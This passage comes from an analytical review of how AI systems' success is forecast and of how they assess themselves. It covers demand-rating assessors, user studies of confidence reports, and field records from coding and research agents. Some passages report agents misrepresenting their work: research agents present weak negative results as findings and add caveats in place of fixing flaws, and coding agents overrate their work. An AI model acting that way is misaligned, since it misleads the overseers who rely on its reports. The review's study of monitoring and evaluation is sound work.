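| AUROC: new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| AUROC: new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
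| Calibration error: new questions | 1.1% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Calibration error: new tasks | 2.2% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Calibration error: new benchmarks | 3.7% | 11.4% | 12.1% |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings discriminated no better than the trained Llama, but they were better calibrated. Training also took four seconds per system instead of 300 hours, not counting the work of rating the questions. On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings discriminated better than Llama. The word summary fell to about chance on new benchmarks, perhaps because it had mostly learned to recognise which benchmark a question came from.

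An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to help decide which work to check first, but too low to justify leaving the rest unchecked. Part of that score may come from distinguishing the battery's easy benchmarks from its hard ones, so an owner whose tasks are all about equally hard should probably expect a lower AUROC.

On new benchmarks, the assessor's AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, which was the strongest model tested and is the kind people now use. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are far stronger than o1 and would presumably fail even fewer of these questions, so their assessors would need to be trained on harder ones.

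The assessor predicted success on new questions best for GPT-4o (0.88), which also produced the ratings. The ratings might mainly record what GPT-4o itself finds difficult, but this is probably not the main reason for the result, because the two assessors that didn't use the ratings also predicted GPT-4o best.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that *Nature* published a version of the study on 1 April 2026. Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to come from the preprint's AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not accuracies and were measured on new questions from familiar tasks. An accuracy figure for GPT-4o should be compared with 71%, because the model answered 71% of the questions correctly and always predicting success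 would be right that often.

Studies by Prunty et al. and Romero-Alvarado et al. build on this method, but both share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent replication.

### Does good prediction show that the abilities exist?

The assessor's success is evidence that the ratings contain information about what makes tasks hard. It is weaker evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities, because the assessor learns directly from the ratings and the graded answers and never uses the ability profile.

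Zhou and colleagues found that the six most informative ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. They also say that unusualness, length and unguessability account for an important share of the predictability, none of which is an ability of the system. A model might fail a question rated high for metacognition because the question is long, and the assessor would predict the failure correctly whether the cause was the length or the metacognition required.

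The ratings for learning and abstraction also correlated above 0.8 with those for two other demands. Zhou and colleagues reply that two demands are distinct if someone could write a task that is high on one and low on the other. This is a reasonable test of whether the concepts differ, but it doesn't show that systems have a separate ability for each. For example, a teacher can easily write an algebra problem that needs no geometry, but the pupils in a particular school who are good at algebra might always be the ones good at geometry.

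Faulty questions can lower an assessor's AUROC, just as faulty tests can lower a coding agent's. Zhou and colleagues argue that flawed questions and automated grading make their assessor look worse than it is. That is plausible if the errors are random, but an assessor could also raise its AUROC by learning which kinds of question have bad answer keys. It would then be predicting how answers are marked rather than whether they are correct.

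A more direct test would change one demand and keep the others constant. If researchers attribute a failure to weak logic based on a system's profile, they could simplify the logic while keeping the subject, length and format the same, and see whether the system succeeds. They could then simplify something that is unimportant according to the profile and check whether the system still fails. Mayne and colleagues tested models' explanations of themselves in a similar way, by changing the facts of a case and seeing what happened.

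### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used ability profiles to study which workplace tasks suit an AI system. They took 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and dropped the two demands on which their raters disagreed. Many of the other 16 demands were correlated across questions, so they merged these into eight broader ones, such as language, social cognition, and planning and simulating actions.

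Their model has to combine several demands into one chance of success. It first calculates a margin for each demand, which is the system's capability minus the level required. It then combines the margins m with a *soft minimum*:

combined margin = −log((1/K) × Σ e^(−m))

K is the number of demands the task makes. Suppose a system exceeds a task's language demand by 2 but falls short of its planning demand by 2. Leaving out a constant for overall difficulty, the three ways of combining the margins give different forecasts:

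| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average, so a strength offsets a weakness | 0 | 50% |
| Soft minimum | −1.3 | 21% |
| Weakest link only | −2 | 12% |

Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents with known capabilities. They generated the agents' answers and estimated the capabilities from those answers alone. Across agents, the correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability.

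The simulation shows that, if the model is right, the questions contain enough information to separate the eight capabilities. It can't show that the model is right, because the researchers used the same model to generate the answers and to interpret them. They chose the soft minimum because it gave good recovery in simulation, and left it to future work to test whether real systems fail in this way.

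The simulation also showed a limit to profiling each system separately. When each agent had its own constant for overall difficulty, the method recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses but not its general level, for which the correlation was only 0.12. Estimating one constant for all the agents raised that correlation to 0.98. So in this version of the method, the estimate of a system's overall level depends partly on the other systems in the study.

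For the jobs, 410 employees in six fields chose the most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the capabilities each activity needed. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of six systems for all 18 activities, and the order of the other five changed little from one activity to another. Someone choosing among these systems would therefore have learned little from the profiles except which was strongest overall.

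The points measure how important a capability is to a task, not how much of it the task requires. Arranging a team lunch and scheduling a factory might both be 70% planning and so get the same suitability score, although a system could easily manage one and fail the other. Averaging also requires the capabilities to be on comparable scales, but Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level 4 demand on one capability equals a level 4 demand on another.

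They describe the scores as comparative and advise using them to choose what to pilot. They did not check the scores against how well any system did the work. They also acknowledge that employees may overlook skills they use automatically, and that an AI system may do a job differently from a person. Accenture, a consulting firm, supported the research.

### When more is not better

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that too much or too little of a *propensity*, which is a tendency such as caution or a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, can cause failure. Propensities therefore don't fit item response theory, they argue, because it assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success.

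They give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an ideal band with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and multiply two logistic curves:

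P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). They adjust A and the slope a so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band and about 50% at each limit. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With their standard settings, a system at −1 would always choose correctly, one at 1 would do so 54% of the time, and one at 3 would do so 4% of the time. If U is infinite, so that no amount of the propensity is too much, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

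In February 2026, researchers tested a method for estimating a model's propensities from its choices. They instructed 12 models to be, for example, more cautious or more reckless, and then estimated each propensity. The estimates mostly followed the instructions, with exceptions such as one model whose measured introversion hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency when researchers deliberately create one.

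The evidence that propensities improve forecasts is weaker. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensity ratings to an assessor that already had the 18 demand ratings, and tested it on six existing benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of training, AUROC rose by an average of only 0.019 and improved for 10 of the 12 models. When training included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The added ratings describe the questions, not the models' own tendencies, so these results don't test whether a system's measured caution predicts its failures.

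### An outside forecast or the system's own?

An assessor and a system can both forecast the system's success, but their forecasts can be compared only on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with other assessors, not with the 15 models' own forecasts. The assessor's AUROC of 0.84 therefore can't be compared with the lower figures that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents, whose tasks were all long and difficult.

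Zhang et al. and Hathidara compared separate predictors with the agents' stated confidence on the same tasks, and the predictors mostly did better. But those predictors had access to the attempt, while an assessor based on demand ratings uses only the task.

The assessor is therefore a useful baseline for claims about self-knowledge. If 19 numbers about a question can predict a model's success well, a model that predicts its own success equally well may only be recognising hard questions. To find out, researchers could predict success from the ratings alone, from the model's forecast alone, and from both together. If adding the forecast to the ratings improves the prediction on new tasks, the forecast contains information that the ratings lack. This would still not prove privileged access, because a different model's forecast might improve the prediction just as much. The test should therefore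 include another model's forecast for comparison.

The choice between an assessor and the system's own forecast also depends on what evidence the owner has. An assessor needs many graded answers from the system it predicts, and may need a new set for a new version of that system. The system's own forecast is available immediately, but nobody can tell how much to trust it without some graded results.

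## Studies of people who receive a system's self-assessment or explanation

An accurate forecast, whether from an assessor or from the system itself, is of little use to an owner who misunderstands or ignores it. User studies therefore measure what people believe and do after they receive a forecast.

Norton and colleagues divide the exchange between a robot and a person into four stages:

1. The robot assesses its own proficiency.
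2. It communicates the result.
3. The person works out what the message means.
4. The robot observes the person's response, and may then reassess itself or explain again.

### How an accurate estimate gets lost

Suppose the robot that fills bins with screws correctly calculates that it will probably fail to pick up one screw that is too big for its gripper, but will manage all the small ones. If it can't refer to particular objects, it can only tell the person that its confidence is low. The person may then take over the whole job, including the small screws the robot would have handled well.

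A better message can still fail at the third stage, which Norton and colleagues split into perception, comprehension and projection. Perception can fail in a noisy workshop, where the person may hear "I am unlikely to succeed" but miss the words that name the screw. Comprehension can fail when someone hears every word but knows only about the small screws, and so thinks the robot means one of those. Projection is using the message to plan what to do next. A person who understands which screw is the problem might stand it upright to make it easier to grasp, but that won't help if the gripper can't open wide enough. Explaining the low estimate could prevent that mistake.

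At the fourth stage, the robot has to detect what the person did. If she swaps the large screw for a small one and the robot misses the change, it will keep reporting low confidence even though the job is now easy. Her questions can also be hard to interpret, because frequent communication is a sign of good teamwork in some settings and of confusion in others.

Researchers can test for some of these losses separately. They can ask the person to repeat the message, as pilots do for air traffic controllers, or pause a simulation and ask what the robot will do next. Another measure, *congruity*, is how closely the person's expectations match the robot's, whether or not either is right. If the robot wrongly expects to lift the bin and the person believes it, their congruity is perfect even though the robot spills the screws.

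### Reports from a robot driver

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to steer a simulated robot across a grid. The robot could drive itself, but participants could take over or hand back control at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris could push the robot off course, but only when the robot was driving itself. The map showed the area around the robot and left unexplored areas dark.

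The robot gave no report in some tasks, while in others a sentence above the map stated its confidence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The scale had five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the label came from 100 simulations of the task, while for others the computer picked it at random. Some participants also had a robot that drove well, while others had one that made random moves about half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of robot or report they had.

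Participants earned a bonus based on points. Each task started with 5 points, and a participant lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting the task and 0.1 for every move made by hand. These rules let us calculate when a participant should rely on the robot. If a route takes 30 moves and driving by hand always works, doing so earns 5 − 3 = 2 points. Letting the robot drive earns 5 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is the better choice if the robot's chance of success is above 40%.

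Now suppose the robot has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half:

| Who drives | Share of tasks given to the robot | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, every time | 100% | 2.75 |
| Robot, on the 90% tasks only | 50% | 3.25 |
| Robot, on the 20% tasks only | 50% | 1.50 |
| Participant, every time | 0% | 2.00 |

The second and third participants rely on the robot equally often, but one earns more than twice as much as the other. Trust is a willingness to rely on the robot, whereas *appropriate reliance* means relying on it when, and only when, it will do better than the alternative. A report can therefore make things worse by increasing trust in every situation, or be very useful without changing the average level of trust.

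In the experiment, participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, but they also aborted more tasks. Conlon and colleagues report how the tasks ended but not how many points participants earned, so it is hard to say whether the extra aborts were worthwhile. Aborting saves 2 points if the robot would have failed, but loses up to 3 if it would have succeeded. Their statistical test also treats about 900 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

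Participants left more of the driving to the robot when the label was "fair" or better than when it was "bad" or "very bad". All the significant differences were between these two groups of labels, so participants seem to have treated the five labels much like two.

People also tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. In the example above, someone who hands over a random half of the tasks averages about 2.4 points, less than they would get by always letting the robot drive. A poor self-assessment can therefore be worse than none. It is unclear how much harm the random labels did in the experiment, because Conlon and colleagues left them out of the statistical comparison of outcomes.

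The reports had little effect on trust ratings. Participants rated the robot as slightly more capable and reliable when it gave calculated reports, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants thought the questionnaire was about driving rather than how well the robot judged itself.

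Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, later reported that self-assessments improved performance and people's choices about when to take over, and that they did increase trust. The study came from the same team and also used an online navigation task, so it is not an independent replication.

### What users infer from a language model's explanation

Chatbots usually give an answer and some reasons but no confidence figure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could judge from such replies whether the answer was right. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

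In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to participants. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People who read the explanation |
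|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the reader. In Norton and colleagues' scheme, most of the loss probably happened at the second stage, because the explanations didn't express the models' uncertainty.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, which left the models with an accuracy of only 50% to 63%. Participants used to a more accurate chatbot would have guessed too high. But that wouldn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates.

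In the second experiment, the researchers showed another 179 people answers worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were much more confident in an answer when its wording was surer. They were also more confident in an answer with a long explanation than in the same answer with a short one, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

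Similarly, Hong and Roth found that GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. The length effect could matter for coding agents, which often finish a job with a detailed report. But the newest model in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments was GPT-4o mini, and all the questions had short answers, so the size of the effect on someone supervising an agent is unknown.

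Steyvers and colleagues estimated whether people would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's confidence. They filtered the results of the second experiment, keeping only the ratings for which the wording people read matched the model's internal confidence (low, medium or high). When confidence was low, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "not sure". The remaining ratings were better calibrated than those in the first experiment and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

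This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation. Nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or they might stop noticing phrases like "somewhat sure" after seeing them many times.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of the model but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one, and the experiment gave them no other source to consult. A warning such as "I am not sure" may be much more useful to a lawyer who can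 look up the case.

### Explanations that change people's confidence in themselves

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI system has to judge their own chance of success as well as the system's. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of the system affect that judgement.

The first experiment involved 149 German estate agents, who had to predict the listing prices of four apartments. For each one, they either made the prediction themselves or handed it to an AI system without seeing what it would predict. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten agents with the most correct predictions won €50 each.

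Before choosing, about half of the agents saw charts of how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, affected the AI's predictions on average. A separate method calculates these charts after the AI has learned to predict prices, so they aren't a self-explanation, and they may or may not be faithful. The second experiment used the same design, but its 152 participants worked in finance or insurance and predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans.

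| | Estate agents: no charts | Estate agents: charts | Finance workers: no charts | Finance workers: charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in own predictions | 43 points | 29 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 54% | 59% |
| Result, including delegated cases | €335,000 average error | €184,000 average error | 63% correct | 66% correct |

The charts reduced overconfidence in both groups, mainly by lowering people's confidence rather than improving their performance. They had no significant effect on how accurate people expected the AI to be. The estate agents' errors were large enough to suggest some wild guesses, and a few of those can dominate an average. The finance workers' gain of about three percentage points is therefore probably a better guide to what to expect than the estate agents' large improvement.

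von Zahn and colleagues also checked whether the estate agents had simply learned from the charts how to price apartments. Each agent had to decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing any details about it. If the charts had taught them to price better, their own predictions for these apartments should have improved as well, and they didn't. This suggests the charts helped agents recognise which apartments to hand over, though the check rests on only about 80 predictions.

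Even with the charts, the estate agents would have done better by delegating everything to the AI. The AI alone had an average error of €114,000, and a perfect division of the work would have reduced this only to €92,000. In a task like this, almost anything that lowers people's confidence and makes them delegate more will improve the results. A test with an AI that was worse than the agents would show whether the charts also help people keep the work they should do themselves.

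The loan experiment gives some reason for concern that explanations can lower people's confidence even when they are likely to be right. The charts lowered confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on loans that an earlier group had mostly found hard, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on easier loans, which the earlier group had judged correctly about 80.5% of the time. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans grew from about 2 points to 5, which is an improvement, but it was still much smaller than the 34-point gap in the earlier group's accuracy.

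Confidence fell mainly among finance workers who said the AI's approach differed from their own. The drop is reasonable if the charts drew their attention to something they had overlooked. But the approach of an AI that had learned a meaningless pattern would also differ from a good loan officer's, and the charts might make her less confident without good reason.

### Why trust and satisfaction can't validate a self-assessment

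The estate agents' trust in the AI rose by nearly a point on a seven-point scale when they saw the charts. Von Zahn and colleagues estimate that this rise in trust accounts for about 31% of the increase in delegation, but they found no sign that it helped agents choose which apartments to delegate. Better-calibrated confidence did seem to help with that choice. These estimates are less certain than the main results because the researchers randomly assigned the charts but not the trust or the confidence.

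People's trust in the system would also have been a misleading measure of its self-assessments in the other two sets of experiments. The robot's calculated reports reduced failures but barely affected trust ratings, so a developer who relied on trust might have dropped a useful feature. Long explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, so the developer might have added them even though they didn't help.

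Trust is a poor test of a self-assessment's accuracy, partly because users seldom have enough information to check an estimate. If a robot gives itself a 90% chance of success and succeeds, the person watching will probably be satisfied, even if the true chance was 60%. Norton and colleagues include satisfaction checklists among their measures of how well people comprehend a robot's message, which is sensible because an unhappy user may well have found the message confusing. But a clear and polite message can still be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare the robot's estimates with its results on many tasks.

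Better decisions are stronger evidence than trust, although they can also have other causes. The robot's reports may have reduced failures partly by reminding people that the robot could fail, which any warning might do. Researchers could test this by giving one group the real reports and another group the same reports shuffled among the tasks. Both groups would see the same number of warnings, so if the first group did reliably better, its advantage would have to come from seeing the warnings on the right tasks.

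## Records of performance in real use

Researchers who run a user study can mark the results. In real use, often nobody does, and the record contains only counts of things that were easy to log:

- *interventions*, when a person takes over or corrects the system;
- *requests for help*, when the system stops and asks;
- *abandoned tasks*, which the person or the system gives up on;
- *rejected work*, which the system finishes but the person won't use.

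All four counts are ambiguous. A programmer may reject working code because her plans have changed, or accept faulty code because she didn't notice the fault. Requests for help are the closest to self-assessment, because they always come from the system. The other counts can test self-assessment only if the record also shows how confident the system was at the time.

### Disengagements of self-driving cars

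California's disengagement reports show how hard it is to interpret even a simple count. A disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode during a test because the technology failed or the test driver took over for safety. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

It is tempting to rank companies by miles per disengagement. But suppose two companies use identical cars, which disengage once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 1,000 miles in the city:

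| | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 91 | 1,099 |

Company A looks nearly five times better only because of where it drives.

The rate also depends on who decides to intervene. If a car is slow to brake for a cyclist, a nervous driver may take over at once, while a calmer one waits and sees the car stop safely. Only the nervous driver's takeover is counted, even though the car behaved the same way both times. A company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous.

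A single total also combines handovers that the car starts with takeovers by the driver, which Norton and colleagues would count separately.

Companies don't have to report disengagements when they operate under a deployment permit, which covers service beyond testing. The reports therefore omit much of the driving that most resembles ordinary use. A company's reported disengagement rate may also get worse while its cars improve if it moves its familiar routes to a deployment permit and tests only on new routes.

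The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including the notices that police issue when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. It adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists wider collision reporting and required data on miles travelled. According to Inside Global Tech, the rules also tighten the requirements for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Collisions and police notices depend less than disengagements do on how readily a test driver takes over. But they still depend on where the cars drive, and neither shows whether a car detected that it was in difficulty.

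### When a coding agent stops to ask

Language-model agents leave similar records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but less often than it stopped to ask questions, and their interruptions rose more slowly with complexity than its questions did.

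As with the cars, the number of interruptions depends partly on the person. People who had used Claude for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Anthropic points out that newcomers tend to approve each action before it happens, which leaves them less reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong, so their higher rate doesn't mean Claude did worse work for them.

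The study also sorted the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
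| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of Claude's stops are clearly judgements about its own ability. An agent that asks for a password may be certain it can do the rest of the job, and one that offers a choice of approaches may be unsure only about the user's preference. Similarly, many interruptions aren't evidence of failure, since a person who stops the agent because she has enough help may be pleased with it.

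Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude stops.

That caution is justified, because an agent could produce the same pattern while knowing only whether a task is simple or complex. For example, an agent might ask for help at random on 10% of simple tasks and 20% of complex ones. If it would fail 300 of 1,000 complex tasks without help, it would ask about roughly 200 of the 1,000, and only about 60 of those would be tasks it would have failed. An agent that predicted its failures perfectly and asked equally often would make all 200 requests on tasks it would have failed, yet the two agents would have identical request rates. Once a person has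 answered a request, the record can't show whether the agent would have managed alone.

### Success as judged by a company's own models

Some field records include outcomes. Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both changes would be expected from a better agent, but Claude itself classified the tasks and judged which had succeeded, and the staff may also have become better at instructing it.

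OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a task would take a person, as in METR's time horizons. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, so an agent can qualify even if it needs frequent correction.

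Some interventions may only have saved time or changed the goal, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the successes would have been failures without help. It also covers only successful tasks, so it can't show how often people intervened in tasks that still failed. Trends in interventions are hard to interpret because a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. A person supervising four agents may correct each one less often, even if each needs just as much correction.

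OpenAI used another AI agent to classify outcomes and left out the uncertain cases. If, for example, 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The uncertain cases are also likely to include the subtle errors that people most need an agent to recognise.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

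Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

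The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured was fully autonomous. The ratings draw on internal records such as messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model may overrate work like its own, or accept an agent's confident summary in the records without checking it. If the rating model changed between February and August, that change might also explain some of the rise.

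A constant bias is less likely to explain the whole rise. Suppose the rater always mistakes a tenth of AL3 work for AL4. If half the work had been at AL3 in February, the index would have been at least 5%, but it was under 1%. So an error of that size is possible only if little of the work was at AL3 in February. Outsiders could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing its verdicts.

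Even a perfect rating would measure only who did the work, not how well they did it. A task that Claude led badly still counts as one it led, so the index can't show whether Claude knew which tasks it could handle.

Anthropic has published other figures from real use that have a similar limitation. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detects it.

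Outsiders have started to examine such records. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the estimate may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. The review is independent evidence about the pace of progress, but it doesn't validate the index's 26%.

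### Research judged by people who had done it

Experts have judged agents' open-ended research much more harshly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

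The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

Although this was a trial rather than a field record, it shows what outside judgement can add. At OpenAI, researchers chose which tasks to delegate and people could correct the agents along the way, whereas Kirgis and colleagues chose the questions and left the agents to work alone. The trial's results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's, and with a quarter of Anthropic's research work being at AL4, since a person still supervises at that level.

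The agents had to submit their drafts for AI review, both by a second agent and by outside tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both stopped with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standard. They monitored the quality of their work reasonably well but were poor at acting on what they found, whereas coding agents that overrate their work on benchmarks have a problem with the monitoring itself.

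Two rejected papers can't show that the reviews distinguish good research from bad, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This bias would matter more with a borderline paper, but Kirgis and colleagues consider these papers bad enough that it probably didn't decide the result, which seems fair given the scores.

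### People choose what to delegate

Selection also biases field records, because people tend to delegate the tasks they expect to go well. Someone who gives an agent only routine bugs to fix will record a high success rate, which doesn't predict how the agent would do on the bugs she kept for herself.

Selection can even make a better agent look worse. In this invented example, an upgrade improves an agent on both easy and hard tasks, and its owner responds by trusting it with more hard ones:

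| | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 90 | 90% | 10 | 30% | 84% |
| After the upgrade | 50 | 96% | 50 | 50% | 73% |

An agent that always gave itself an 84% chance would go from perfectly calibrated to 11 points overconfident.

Comparing tasks of the same kind and length partly corrects for people choosing which tasks to give an AI system. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 found that Claude's success rate in real use falls as the time a person would need for the task rises, so it makes sense to adjust for length. But people also choose among similar tasks for reasons that the record does not show. For example, a programmer may fix a short bug herself because she knows it is difficult.

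The agent's own confidence also affects which outcomes are recorded. If it turns down every task that it gives less than a 50% chance of success, the record contains no outcomes for those tasks, so nobody can tell whether it was right to refuse them. Companies then choose which results to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

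### What a field study would need to record

To test self-assessment in the field, a study has to record the system's estimate, what the system or the person then did, and an outcome judged by someone independent. A log for a coding agent might look like this:

| Task | Estimate | Action | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a date error | 90% | Agent finished alone | Correct |
| Speed up a search | 85% | Agent finished alone | Wrong results for long queries |
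| Move a database | 40% | Agent asked for help | Correct, after a person changed the plan |
| Rewrite the billing code | 30% | Agent declined | None |

Most of the records described here would show only that the agent asked for help once and declined once. With the estimates and verdicts, the owner can also see that the agent was confident about the search task but got it wrong. Over hundreds of tasks, she could calculate calibration and discrimination for the work the agent finished alone, and check whether it acted on its doubts.

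The agent has to log its estimate before anyone intervenes, because a correction would change the estimate. The judge shouldn't see the estimate or the agent's closing report, because a long explanation can make people more confident in wrong answers. For open-ended work, one judge may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

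Grading a random sample of the tasks that drew no complaints gives an estimate of unreported failures, and takes less work than grading every task. Suppose users complain about 30 of 1,000 tasks, and a check of 100 others chosen at random finds ten faulty. The 970 tasks without complaints then probably include about 97 faulty ones, so the success rate is nearer 87% than 97%.

The database and billing tasks need a further test, because the log can't show what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead without asking. The project's owner could pick some of these tasks at random and let the agent attempt them on a copy of the project, without answering its question. If the agent fails most of them and succeeds at most of the tasks it didn't ask about, it is asking at the right times. This test would be unsafe for a self-driving car on a public road, so its engineers would have to replay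 the scene in a simulator. The result would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of the road.
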